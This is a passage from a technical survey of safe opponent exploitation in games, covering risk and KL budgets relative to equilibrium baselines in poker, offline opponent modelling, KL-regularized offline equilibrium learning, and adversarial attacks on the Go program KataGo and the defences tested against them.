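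The drawback is slow learning. In a 1,000-round match of rock-paper-scissors, δ is one third and R is about 141, so the learning algorithm starts with a weight of 0.7%. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time, always playing paper earns 0.25 points a round more than the baseline. At that rate, the weight would take about 2,250 rounds to double for the first time, more than twice the length of the match. In a match of ten million rounds, the learner would stop using the baseline after about three million.

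### Why the baseline has to randomise

The bound depends on δ because the learner gets its data from the baseline's randomness. If the baseline plays every action from time to time, the learner finds out how well each one does without departing from the baseline. But an action that the baseline takes once in 1,000 rounds gives the learner little information, and estimates of its loss vary widely because each observed loss is multiplied by up to about 1,000.

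Müller and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence entirely. For some baselines, any algorithm with constant regret to the baseline must have regret of order √(T/δ) to some other strategy, apart from a smaller correction term. Their proof uses a baseline that takes one action with probability 1 − δ and another with probability δ. Suppose the rarer action is better. A learner that follows the baseline tries this action about δT times in T rounds. It can't try the action much more often, because each extra trial would add to its regret to the baseline if the action were worse. With that many observations, it can't detect a margin much below 1/√(δT) between the two actions, and missing a margin of that size for T rounds gives regret of order √(T/δ).

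With δ = 0.01 and a million rounds, the lower bound is about 10,000 and the algorithm's guarantee about 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Müller and colleagues close this gap for payoffs that come from a fixed random process, but not for payoffs that an adversary chooses.

If the baseline always takes the same action, δ is zero and the guarantee disappears. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) had already shown that no learner can avoid this problem. It considers a learner designed to have especially low regret relative to one favoured action, as for a company trying new strategies that wants to lose little if its existing one turns out to be best. If the worst-case regret to the favoured action is B over n rounds with K actions, the worst-case regret to some other action is at least of order nK/B, which is linear in n when B is constant.

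With two actions and a million rounds, a learner can have a regret of 1,000 to each action, ignoring constants. Cutting the regret to the favoured action to 10 raises the regret to the other to about 100,000. If the regret to the favoured action is held constant, the regret to the other grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the learner may miss a better action for the whole match. Lattimore contrasts this with learners that see the payoff of every action after each round, which can have constant regret to one action while barely increasing the regret to the rest, because they learn about the alternatives without trying them.

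Many equilibrium policies lie between these extremes and never use some of the actions. For these policies, Müller and colleagues suggest running the algorithm only on the actions the policy uses. The learner still loses at most a constant amount, but it can exploit only the mistakes that it can profit from using those actions. If the equilibrium policy always plays a single action, the learner has no other policy to try.

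### Games with several decisions

Müller and colleagues extend the method to games such as poker, where the learner sees only the line of play that actually occurred. The regret to the baseline is again at most 1, with payoffs now scaled so that each stage of the game is worth between −1 and 1. The regret to the best fixed strategy is at most of order

(1/δ) × √(X H³ T)

where X is the number of situations the learner can distinguish and H is the number of stages.

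But δ now has a stricter meaning, the smallest probability that the baseline's own choices give to any complete sequence of its actions. The probabilities at each decision multiply, so a baseline that chooses uniformly among three actions at four successive decisions has a δ of 1/81. In a long game, δ is so small that the bound is useful only for a very large number of rounds.

They tested the algorithm in Kuhn poker, where the equilibrium policy never takes some actions. On the actions it does take, δ is one third. They ran each experiment five times, with 1,000 hands per match, and compared the algorithm with an equilibrium policy and an ordinary learning algorithm with no baseline. They used three weak opponents: one played an equilibrium strategy but always bet with a jack, one raised or called only with a king or queen, and one played at random in a fifth of the hands.

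An equilibrium policy won nothing extra from the player who always bet with a jack, and less than it could have from the player who waited for a king or queen. The ordinary learner exploited both players, but lost money at first while it explored. The phased algorithm started with the equilibrium policy, then won about as fast as the ordinary learner, without the initial loss. Against the partly random player, it did only slightly better than the equilibrium policy. In matches between the three methods, the phased algorithm and the equilibrium policy never fell behind, and both won money from the ordinary learner.

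These results show that the method can work, but they don't show that it works this quickly under the theorem's conditions. With the theorem's value of R, 1,000 hands would be far too few to finish the first phase, so the tests probably used less cautious settings.

### When the opponent reacts

The limit on losses holds against every opponent, including one that watches the learner and changes strategy. An equilibrium baseline earns at least the value of the game against every move the opponent makes, and the learner's total is at most one unit below the baseline's.

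The guarantee of winnings is weaker when the opponent reacts to the learner. Regret compares the learner with a fixed strategy facing *the same sequence* of opponent moves. If the opponent chose its moves in advance, the learner would have earned the fixed strategy's winnings by playing it. But an opponent who reacts would have made different moves. It may overplay rock only while the learner stays near the baseline, and return to uniform play as soon as the learner starts to win. The learner then has low regret but also low winnings. Constant paper would have done well against the recorded moves, but the opponent would never have made those moves against constant paper.

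Müller and colleagues leave open to what extent a learner can have both guarantees against adaptive opponents in zero-sum games. Most research on exploiting adaptive opponents, such as other learning algorithms, concerns games where the players' interests are not completely opposed.

### Checking each policy before playing it

Li and Huang set a fixed limit for each hand instead of a budget for the match. Their program, CS-RNR (confidence-scheduled restricted responses), tests the exploitability of every restricted Nash response before using it. In an 800-hand match of Leduc hold'em, it re-evaluates its policy after 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640 hands.

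Each time, the program first looks for reliable evidence of a weakness. It sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 classes, by hand strength and whether the opponent faces a raise, and counts the actions in each class. It computes a confidence interval for how often the opponent takes each action. These intervals are wide enough to stay valid however often the program checks them. Against a fixed opponent, and under some simplifying assumptions about how the data arise, the chance of any false alarm during the match is at most 5%.

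The program treats a deviation as confirmed only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Its opponent model then uses the end of the interval nearest to equilibrium, which is the smallest deviation that fits the data. For example, if an equilibrium player would call 30% of the time and the interval runs from 45% to 65%, the model uses 45%.

Next, the program computes a restricted response to this model and checks its exploitability. If the exploitability is over the limit, the program lowers p, the weight on the model. Otherwise it tries up to two higher values of p and checks each resulting policy the same way. It plays the approved policy unchanged until the next review.

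Li and Huang compared CS-RNR with a binary gate, a program that either plays an equilibrium policy or fully exploits its opponent. When the gate detects a possible weakness, it tests a counter-strategy on 10% of hands, and it switches to a full best response once it has won enough on those hands to confirm an advantage. The table gives average gains in payoff per hand over the last fifth of each match, and the computing time for one candidate policy.

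| Game | CS-RNR | Binary gate | Time to compute a response | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 0.209 | 0.034 | 6.6 s | 3 ms |
| Liar's Dice | 0.181 | 0.031 | 3.9 s | 22 ms |
| Leduc hold'em with five ranks | 0.008 | 0.002 | 34.8 s | 12 ms |

In Leduc, CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much as the gate. The gate lost money overall against three of the 24 opponents because it kept spending it on inconclusive tests, while CS-RNR lost to none. Most of CS-RNR's advantage over the gate comes from hedged responses, not from adjusting p, since restricted responses with a fixed p of 0.5 had already gained 0.193 with the same opponent model. A full best response to each opponent's true strategy would have gained 1.169, so CS-RNR gained less than a fifth of what was possible.

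Li and Huang tested the limit against three adaptive opponents in each game. One computed a best response to every new policy, one feigned a weakness and then switched to a best response, and one played an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before deviating. In 36,000 hands over the three games, the learner's expected loss never exceeded the exploitability the program had calculated by more than 0.005. In Leduc, the feigning opponent won an average of 0.009 a hand, compared with 1.25 against the same program with no limit.

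This audit mainly confirms that the software works. Exploitability already accounts for the worst possible opponent, so no opponent could have broken the limit unless the program had miscalculated exploitability or played a policy other than the one it checked.

The safeguards limit gains more than losses. The program needs about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, but an 800-hand match provides between 40 and 155 for each class. A version suited to longer matches played 12 opponents with many small weaknesses, and found something to exploit in one of them after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In the five-rank game, Li and Huang also built three opponents that made large mistakes in one rare situation. A best response would have won 1.30 to 1.39 a hand from them, but CS-RNR gained nothing in 800 hands because the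 situation came up too rarely.

### A KL budget for the session

Hu and colleagues limit total departure from the baseline instead of exploitability. Their program, SafeAdapt-Poker, subtracts every departure from the running KL budget described earlier and plays the baseline once the budget is used up. The budget is fixed for the whole session, and winnings do not increase it.

At each decision, SafeAdapt-Poker chooses how much of its risk budget to use by comparing several mixtures of the baseline with a policy learned from the opponent's public actions. One model estimates the probability that each mixture would lose more than a set tolerance if the program returned to the baseline afterwards. A second model estimates how much the program could earn later with the budget that the mixture would use. The program discards the mixtures that are too risky, then picks the remaining one with the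 largest expected gain minus this future value. It also compares the opponent's recent actions with earlier ones and returns to the baseline if they differ too much.

Hu and colleagues trained the second model on pairs of simulated continuations with the same cards and the same opponent but different remaining budgets. They tested it in sessions where small opportunities came early and larger ones late. The full program spent 22% of its budget before the larger opportunities began, compared with 33% for a version without the second model. It still had enough budget for 78% of the larger opportunities, compared with 63% for the other version.

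The next table gives results from Leduc hold'em, all relative to the baseline. It includes OX-Search, the strongest search method tested, which comes from *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024).

| Program | Gain against weak opponents | Result against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAdapt-Poker | 0.072 | −0.013 |
| With no limit on divergence | 0.104 | −0.092 |
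| Retrained without the session budget | 0.078 | −0.051 |
| With the budget but neither learned model | 0.057 | −0.047 |
| OX-Search | 0.059 | −0.030 |
| Restricted Nash response | 0.041 | −0.042 |
| Full best response | 0.110 | −0.185 |

Without any limit on divergence, the program gained about 45% more but lost seven times as much to its worst opponent. The effect was smaller when Hu and colleagues retrained the program without the session budget, perhaps because the program's other safeguards remained. Even with the budget, the program without the two learned models lost 0.047 to its worst opponent, nearly four times as much as the full version. Adding only the model of immediate risk reduced that loss to 0.020.

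These low losses therefore depend partly on learned estimates, which deception makes less reliable. When an opponent feigned a weakness and then switched, the average loss on departures accepted by the risk model rose from 0.012 to 0.025. The program still recovered faster than its rivals. It started beating the baseline again after about 12 hands, compared with 22.5 for OX-Search.

The "worst opponent" in the table is the worst of the opponents tested, not a best response. Hu and colleagues separately measured exploitability for single hands, with the program's memory and remaining budget held fixed, and found an average of 0.026, compared with 0.016 for the baseline. They did not compute the best strategy for an opponent who plans over a whole session and tries to manipulate the program's memory.

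### How much each budget allows

Applying the four guarantees to Leduc hold'em makes them comparable. With Li and Huang's stakes, a player can win or lose at most 13 chips in a hand. The table gives the largest expected loss each method permits over 800 hands if the baseline is an exact equilibrium.

| Method | Budget | Largest expected loss over 800 hands |
|---|---|---|
| Risking expected winnings | Gifts received so far | 0 chips |
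| Phased mixing | One unit, plus earlier gains | 13 chips |
| KL budget | 0.04 nats for the session | 104 chips |
| CS-RNR | Exploitability of 0.15 in each hand | 120 chips |

The KL figure comes from applying the bound to each hand separately. The worst case spreads the budget evenly, at 0.00005 nats a hand, and the expected loss on each hand can then reach 13 × √0.0001 = 0.13 chips. Applied to the whole session at once, the bound would allow an expected loss of about 2,900 chips.

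The stricter budgets leave less room for profit in a match of this length. With a zero budget, the learner must wait for gifts. Phased mixing would barely get past its first phase in 800 hands, but its permitted loss would still be 13 chips in a much longer match. The limit for CS-RNR would keep growing by 0.15 a hand, because the program doesn't save unused risk or reduce its risk after a loss. A designer could combine the two ideas by using Ganzfried and Sandholm's balance to lower the limit on each hand as losses accumulate.

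The methods also differ in how far they scale. Ganzfried and Sandholm's learner must solve for a new ε-safe best response whenever its balance or opponent model changes. Phased mixing needs no opponent model and updates its policy with simple formulas, but its guarantee of winnings weakens quickly as games get longer. CS-RNR takes seconds to compute each response, and its check requires searching the whole game tree, which is infeasible in full-size poker. Li and Huang say the main direction for future work is finding approximate checks that remain valid in larger games.

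SafeAdapt-Poker is the only one of the four with results in no-limit hold'em, and those are for a simplified version. Preparing it took about 27 hours of computing, mostly to generate training examples, but each decision takes 3.6 milliseconds. It won 42.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand more than the baseline, and did 9.6 worse than the baseline against the worst of 12 opponents. On the same two measures, OX-Search won 34.2 more and did 17.2 worse. An automated opponent that searched for weaknesses won 34.2 per hand from SafeAdapt-Poker and 42.6 from the baseline. That search looks only a short way ahead, so a true best response could win more from either.

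## Learning from limited experience of the opponent

Risk budgets limit what a learner can lose to a deceptive opponent, but a learner can also lose to an opponent that isn't deceptive because it has seen too little of that opponent's play. Suppose the opponent chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability, so that every reply earns zero on average. After 12 rounds, there is a 54% chance that at least one reply will appear to earn 0.25 or more per round. Since all replies are actually worth zero, a learner that chooses the one with the highest estimate is choosing the one it has overestimated most.

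In a game with many situations, the errors also vary from one to another. The learner has often seen the situations that its baseline and the opponent's habits commonly lead to, but has rarely or never seen the others. The further it moves from the baseline, the more its results depend on these less familiar situations. This is a reason to stay near the baseline even if the opponent isn't hostile, though the reason weakens as data accumulate.

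### Comparing two policies under the same model

Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, study the problem without an opponent. A company, for example, has data on how its customers respond and wants a policy that does at least as well as its current one. The learner first estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. For each state and action, it also calculates a limit e on the sum of the absolute errors in those probabilities:

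e = √( (2/N) × ln(S × A × 2^S / δ) )

N is the number of times that action was observed in that state, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one of the limits is wrong. With 10 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, e is 0.52 after 100 observations and 0.052 after 10,000. With six or fewer observations, e is above 2, the largest possible error, so the data do not rule out any possibility.

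The learner then considers every model ξ within these limits and solves

max_π min_ξ [ J(π, ξ) − J(π₀, ξ) ]

where J(π, ξ) is the return of policy π if ξ is the true model. The baseline π₀ scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero. It therefore does no worse than the baseline under any model that fits the data.

Both returns in this formula use the same model. A more common test accepts a new policy only if its lowest return over all the models is above the baseline's highest. Petrik and colleagues show how this can reject an obvious improvement. In their example, the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in the first state, which the learner understands perfectly. Both policies take the same action in the second state, where the result is either +10 or −10. The new policy's worst return is −9 and the baseline's best is +10, so the common test rejects the new policy. But the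 uncertain result is the same for both policies, so the new one is better by 1 in either case.

The best policy may need to randomise, which is never necessary when the learner knows the model. Suppose one action gains 1 over the baseline under the first of two possible models and nothing under the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected gain of 0.5.

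Using the same model for both policies also makes the problem hard to solve. In an ordinary robust problem, the imagined adversary can choose the worst transitions one state at a time. Here it has to choose transitions that both lower the new policy's return and raise the baseline's, even when the two policies visit the same states. Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Even finding the worst model for a given policy is NP-hard.

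If the learner knows the exact transitions for the baseline's actions, the baseline's return is a fixed number, and standard robust methods can find the best policy in polynomial time. The practical algorithm always assumes this knowledge. The assumption is reasonable if the data came from running the baseline, but an error in the baseline's estimated transitions can invalidate the guarantee.

On a simulated website with little data, this algorithm did much better than the alternatives because it kept to the baseline in poorly understood states and changed the policy elsewhere. Simply optimising the estimated model could produce a policy significantly worse than the baseline. In a second test, the learner traded energy using a battery, and only the price movements were uncertain. The algorithm did best in most cases.

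### From an unknown environment to an unknown opponent

An opponent with a fixed strategy is part of the environment, so the same method applies. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors has played rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25% over N rounds. The limit on the error in these frequencies is e = √((2/N) ln(8/δ)). The worst opponent within this limit plays scissors more often and rock less often, which lowers the value of always playing paper from 0.25 to 0.25 − e. Playing paper two thirds of the time and rock one third is worth at least 0.167 − 0.5e.

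With δ = 0.05, the learner should therefore play the baseline until it has seen 92 rounds, then the two-thirds policy, and constant paper once it has seen 366. A restricted Nash response goes through the same three policies as p rises, but here the amount of data determines when to move on. (The common test would give the same answers in this game, because the uniform baseline earns zero under every model.)

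The calculation assumes that the opponent uses the same strategy in every round. If the opponent switches to playing only scissors after round 366, its new strategy is far outside the limit, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Preparing for every opponent that fits the record

*Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) considers a learner that has recordings of its opponent but cannot practise against it. The learner can simulate the game itself, much as a football team can train after studying videos of its next opponent. It could train a neural network to imitate the opponent and then find a best response to the network, but the network may behave nothing like the opponent in situations missing from the recordings.

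Their learner instead solves

max_π min_μ J(π, μ)

where μ can be any opponent strategy that matches the true one in the recorded situations. Elsewhere the learner prepares for the worst, as it does with data biased responses. With no recordings, it looks for the policy with the best worst-case value. With recordings of every situation, it plays a full best response.

The learner may leave the recorded situations if it would earn more elsewhere even against the worst-case opponent. Wu, Tang and colleagues call this a risk-free deviation. If the opponent keeps to its recorded behaviour, its true strategy is one of those the learner prepared for, so the learner earns at least the worst-case amount it calculated.

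That argument requires the opponent's exact probabilities in each recorded situation, which a limited set of recordings can't supply. The practical algorithm, Constrained Self-Play (CSP), trains an opponent network to beat the learner and penalises it for departing from the recorded actions. Suppose the KL divergence from the opponent's true behaviour to the network's is at most d in every recorded situation. If training finds the exact solution, the learner's guaranteed return falls short of the best possible guarantee by at most

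R√(2d) × (1 + 2γd/(1 − γ)²)

where R is the largest possible return and γ the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, this comes to 28R, which guarantees nothing. For d = 0.0001 it is 0.042R, so the bound is only useful if the network imitates the recorded behaviour almost perfectly.

The KL divergence here restrains the opponent model, and no term keeps the learner near a baseline of its own.

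A small maze illustrates the difference from imitation. Two players race to exits of different values, and the first to reach one wins its value from the other. The learner can head for exits worth 1, 16 or 256, and the more valuable ones are further away. The first opponent goes to a nearby exit if the learner heads for 16, and to a distant one if the learner heads for 256. Its recordings contain only games in which the learner headed for 256, so it appears to always choose the distant exit. The second opponent does always choose the distant exit, and its recordings include games in which the learner headed for 16.

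| Method | First opponent, in training | First opponent, actual game | Second opponent, actual game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat what worked best in the recordings | −64 | −64 | 16 |
| Best response to an imitation network | 16 | −4 | 16 |
| Self-play without recordings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CSP | 1 | 1 | 16 |

CSP used the same settings for both opponents. It headed for 16 only when the recordings showed that doing so was safe.

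In a predator-prey game where the learner controlled three pursuers, CSP scored between 33.6 and 34.7 with each of three sets of recordings, the smallest of which had only ten games against a random player. Training directly against the real opponent gave 34.3. Self-play, which ignores the recordings, gave 29.7, and the best response to an imitation network did worse, scoring between 21.3 and 27.8.

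The next table gives the percentage of games won in two harder environments. In the first, one simulated humanoid robot tries to run past another. The second is a set of short scenarios from a football simulator. Each figure is an average over four opponents for the robot game and five for each football scenario.

| Task | CSP | Best response to imitation network | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running past a blocker | 78 | 64 | 56 |
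| Football, three against one, defending | 61 | 40 | 30 |
| Football, three against one, attacking | 83 | 75 | 74 |
| Football, run, pass and shoot, defending | 59 | 47 | 46 |
| Football, counter-attack, defending | 84 | 59 | 43 |

CSP did best against 17 of the 20 football opponents and tied for best against another. On average, it also did better in the actual games than in training, as expected of a learner that trains against a pessimistic model. The imitation method did much worse in the actual games than in training.

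In the predator-prey game, CSP also beat restricted Nash responses at every value of p tested. That comparison may favour CSP, because Wu, Tang and colleagues describe that method's alternative opponent as playing an equilibrium policy, whereas in the original method it plays freely. They did not test data biased responses, which already handle missing observations.

All these opponents behaved in the tests as they had in the recordings, and nobody trained an opponent to beat CSP. The objective does not protect the learner if an opponent changes its behaviour in recorded situations. Rock-paper-scissors has only one situation, so once the learner has recordings of it, the best strategy under the objective is to always play paper, which has an exploitability of 1.

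### Keeping the opponent model near equilibrium

*Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* (Shen and How, 2022) also restrains the opponent model, but tests the resulting policy against an opponent that adapts. Shen and How first train five policies for each side against one another, as substitutes for equilibrium policies, which would be too hard to compute in their games. The learner then gets ten recorded games against a new opponent and trains against a model of that opponent.

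The model should reproduce the recorded actions, resemble the five policies for the opponent's side, and beat the learner. The first two aims come from Bayesian reasoning, with equilibrium play as the starting assumption and the recordings as the evidence. Shen and How added the third because it could be critical against an opponent who keeps changing.

Li and Huang found that a full best response to an equilibrium player can be highly exploitable, so an opponent model needs to do more than resemble one. If the model also plays to beat the learner, it exposes such weaknesses during training, and the learner can correct them.

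The tests used two simulated robots, a swimmer and an ant, with the joints of each divided between two players. The learner tried to move the robot forwards and the opponent tried to move it backwards. Shen and How trained an opponent to exploit the learner's original policies, then let the learner adapt to it. Meanwhile, a copy of that opponent kept training against the learner's changing policies.

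In the table, adaptation measures success against the first exploiter, and robustness against the second. Training directly against the first exploiter scores 1 for adaptation and 0 for robustness, while training only against the group of five scores 0 for adaptation and 1 for robustness.

| Opponent model | Swimmer, adaptation | Swimmer, robustness | Ant, adaptation | Ant, robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
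| All three aims | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Without resemblance to the group | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Without the recordings | −0.16 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Without trying to beat the learner | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

Without the group's influence, the learner adapted slightly better but became more exploitable than if it had trained directly against the first exploiter. Removing the aim of beating the learner made little difference for the swimmer but reduced robustness for the ant from 0.79 to 0.25.

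These scores are probably somewhat optimistic. Shen and How chose the weights of the three aims separately for each robot, using results against the same two exploiters. The second exploiter was also still learning, so it may have missed weaknesses that a true best response would exploit. The method gives no bound on exploitability.

### Learning an equilibrium from recorded games

A learner that can't simulate the game has to estimate the payoffs and transitions as well. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* studies a learner that has only n recorded games between two players and looks for an equilibrium. The usual precaution is explicit pessimism, which means subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from the estimated payoffs. The paper replaces this with a KL penalty of weight λ on each player for leaving a fixed baseline. (The paper's own coefficient, η, is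 1/λ.)

The main algorithm, ROSE, works backwards from the last of H steps:

1. It fits a function to the recorded results by least squares, to estimate what each pair of actions is worth in each state.
2. In every state, it finds the equilibrium of the penalised one-step game with those estimated payoffs.
3. It uses the value of that equilibrium as the value of reaching the state, then moves back one step.

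Solving all these small games exactly may be too slow, so a second algorithm, SOS-MD, replaces step 2 with T rounds of self-play. Each round shifts the policies towards actions with higher estimated payoffs and pulls them back towards the baselines. Stopping after T rounds adds an error of order 1/√T.

The guarantee requires recordings that cover both equilibrium play and what happens when either player deviates while the other keeps to equilibrium. Otherwise the learner can't tell whether its policy has a weakness. For example, if nobody played scissors in the recorded games of rock-paper-scissors, the learner has no evidence that paper can lose.

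The KL penalty doesn't remove this requirement, because λ doesn't depend on how many observations the learner has. If λ is 0.5 and the learner overestimates by 1 the value of an action it has never observed, the exponential tilt makes that action 7.4 times more likely relative to the others. The guarantee relies on the coverage assumption to rule out such errors.

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, note that the assumption is circular, because a designer has to know the equilibrium to check whether the data are good enough to find it. For games with a single decision, they instead require the data to cover departures from the known baselines. The drawback is that the error bound then includes a factor of exp(m/λ), where m is the number of players and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For two players, it is 7.4 when λ is 1 and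 about 485 million when λ is 0.1.

### A faster rate for an easier game

The main result for ROSE is an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded games, whereas earlier methods had 1/√n. With four times as many games, the bound falls to a quarter instead of a half. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) proves the same rate for two-player zero-sum games with a single decision, and the proof shows where the rate comes from.

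The penalty makes the learner's policy change smoothly with the estimated payoffs. Without it, a tiny error in the estimates can switch the learner from one action to another, with a loss proportional to the error. Against a fixed opponent, if no estimate is wrong by more than x, the penalized learner's payoff minus penalty is at most x²/(2λ) below the best possible. For x = 0.1 and λ = 1.45, that is 0.0034, whereas a best response without the penalty could lose 0.2. The squared error of a least-squares estimate from n observations falls in proportion to 1/n, so the loss does too. Zhang and colleagues show that this still holds when both players' policies depend on the estimates.

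The extension to several steps has a serious gap. The theorem for ROSE requires λ to satisfy a condition that simplifies to

1/λ + ln(1/p_min) ≤ 1/(4H²)

where p_min is the smallest positive probability in either baseline. The right-hand side is never above 0.25. If a baseline randomises anywhere, p_min is at most one half and ln(1/p_min) is at least 0.69, so no λ satisfies the condition. If neither baseline randomises, the penalty rules out every other policy, and there is nothing to learn. As published, the theorem therefore covers no useful case, and the overall bound for SOS-MD depends on the same condition. A different proof may remove the condition, but for now the 1/n rate has better support in games with a single decision.

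Even there, the guarantee concerns the penalised game. It limits how much the players could gain by deviating if they also had to pay the KL penalty for doing so. A real opponent pays no such penalty. If both baselines sometimes take every available action, the learner's exploitability in the original game is at most

(error in the penalised game) + 2λH ln(1/p_min)

More data reduces the first term but not the second. If λ = 0.1, the game has five steps and the baselines give every action a probability of at least 10%, the second term is 2.3. The total payoff in this game is between 0 and 5.

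Lowering λ as the data accumulate reduces the second term, but the error bound for the penalised game grows at least in proportion to 1/λ. The best compromise reduces λ no faster than 1/√n, and the total bound then shrinks no faster than that. These bounds therefore give no better rate for exploitability in the original game than the pessimistic methods did.

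## When the baseline is exploitable or wrongly learned

Most of the methods described so far guarantee that a learner will not do much worse than its baseline. That guarantee is of little use if the baseline is easy to beat. Exact equilibrium policies are available only for fairly small games. In larger problems, the baseline may be an approximate equilibrium policy, a strong program whose worst case nobody has measured, or a model that imitates people.

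### Baselines that only approximate equilibrium

Ganzfried and Sandholm's learner, which risks only what its opponent has given away, needs an exact equilibrium policy to fall back on. Suppose instead that the baseline in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always plays paper then wins 0.1 a round on average.

Jeary and Turrini adapt the method to such baselines by replacing the value of the game with the baseline's worst-case value, v′. After each round, the learner adds its expected payoff minus v′ to its balance. Its expected winnings then average at least v′ a round, whatever the opponent does.

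In the example, v′ is −0.1. While the learner plays the baseline, its balance grows by 0.1 when the opponent plays rock and 0.2 for scissors, and stays the same for paper. Against an opponent who plays uniformly at random, the learner can't expect to earn more than the game's value of 0, but its balance still grows by an average of 0.1 a round. After about nine rounds, the learner can play paper with certainty for one round, which has a worst case 0.9 below v′. A weaker baseline therefore allows more risk, because the designer has accepted a lower minimum. The learner can also do worse than the baseline would against a particular opponent, as long as its average stays above v′.

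Jeary and Turrini tested this in a version of Kuhn poker with four bet sizes. They computed baselines for simpler versions with one, two or three bet sizes and translated them to the full game. The table gives average winnings per hand over 1,000-hand matches, in units of the smallest bet. One opponent plays at random throughout. The other plays at random for 100 hands and then switches to a best response.

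| Bet sizes in the baseline | Baseline's worst case | Baseline against random play | Learner against random play | Baseline against switching opponent | Learner against switching opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.056 | 0.239 | 0.583 | −0.018 | 0.002 |
| 3 | −0.118 | 0.267 | 0.770 | −0.079 | −0.043 |
| 2 | −0.179 | 0.381 | 0.651 | −0.122 | −0.097 |
| 1 | −0.297 | 0.432 | 0.662 | −0.223 | −0.155 |

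The learner beat its baseline in every row, but it didn't overcome the baseline's weaknesses. The baseline with one bet size wins about 43 from the first 100 random hands, so it must lose about 266 over the other 900, or 0.296 a hand, which is almost exactly its worst case. The learner that starts from this baseline still loses 0.155 a hand over the match, while the one that starts from the four-size policy breaks even.

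This method requires the designer to know v′, which means calculating a best response in the full game. In a large game, a search for weaknesses may miss some. The designer's estimate of v′ is then too high, and the learner's winnings can fall below the supposed minimum.

### Superhuman Go programs with a weak worst case

A program can be far stronger than any human and still have a terrible worst case. KataGo is the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. According to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, an adversary beat KataGo in more than 97% of games when KataGo ran at superhuman settings. Researchers trained the adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network it could query. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a closed loop and fails to defend them. Amateurs can copy the strategy, which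 also works against other superhuman Go programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Extra training positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions with looped groups. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues retrained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo.
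- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might have caused the problem. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table shows how often the attackers won and how many positions the defended program searched before each move. KataGo needs to search only about 64 positions per move for superhuman play, while the transformer program needs about 32,768 to reach the level of top humans.

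| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra positions, December 2023 version | New type, without loops | 512 | 91% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 version | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 version | Loop | 65,536 | 27% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 version | Loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Loop, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
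| Nine rounds | Loop, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Loop, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

(The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.)

Training against a known attack worked well. The version of KataGo trained on extra positions never lost to the original adversary, and the nine-round version beat all the earlier attackers in its series. But new attackers found variations that look much the same to a human, using at most 26% of the computing that went into the program they beat. More search made the attacks less successful but did not reliably stop them.

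Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger variety of attacks. The obstacle is the amount of computing required, since training the attackers in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much as training the defenders. They also suggest training a whole population of players. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of such methods in the fighting game *Street Fighter*. The methods generally produced policies that were harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but a newly trained opponent eventually beat every policy more than half the time.

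*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported better results from a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The network reduced the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. However, the estimate comes from 24 existing games played by the original adversary, and the other defences also did well until they faced a new attacker.

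KataGo's creator, David Wu, gives a similar assessment in an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the looped positions it used to misjudge. But Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many combinations of features to cover with examples, and the network will still misjudge some large loops.

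These results matter for any learner that has to stay close to such a program. Suppose the baseline wins 3% of its games against the adversary. With a KL limit of 0.02 over a whole game, the total variation is at most 0.1, so the learner can win at most 13%. With a likelihood-ratio cap of 2 over the whole game, it can win at most 6%. To win half its games, the learner would need a KL divergence of at least 1.08 nats a game against this adversary. A strict limit therefore prevents the learner from fixing the baseline's weaknesses as well as from adding new ones. (A limit on the average divergence over ordinary games would leave more room for a repair, since looped groups are rare in them.)

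### Baselines learned by imitation

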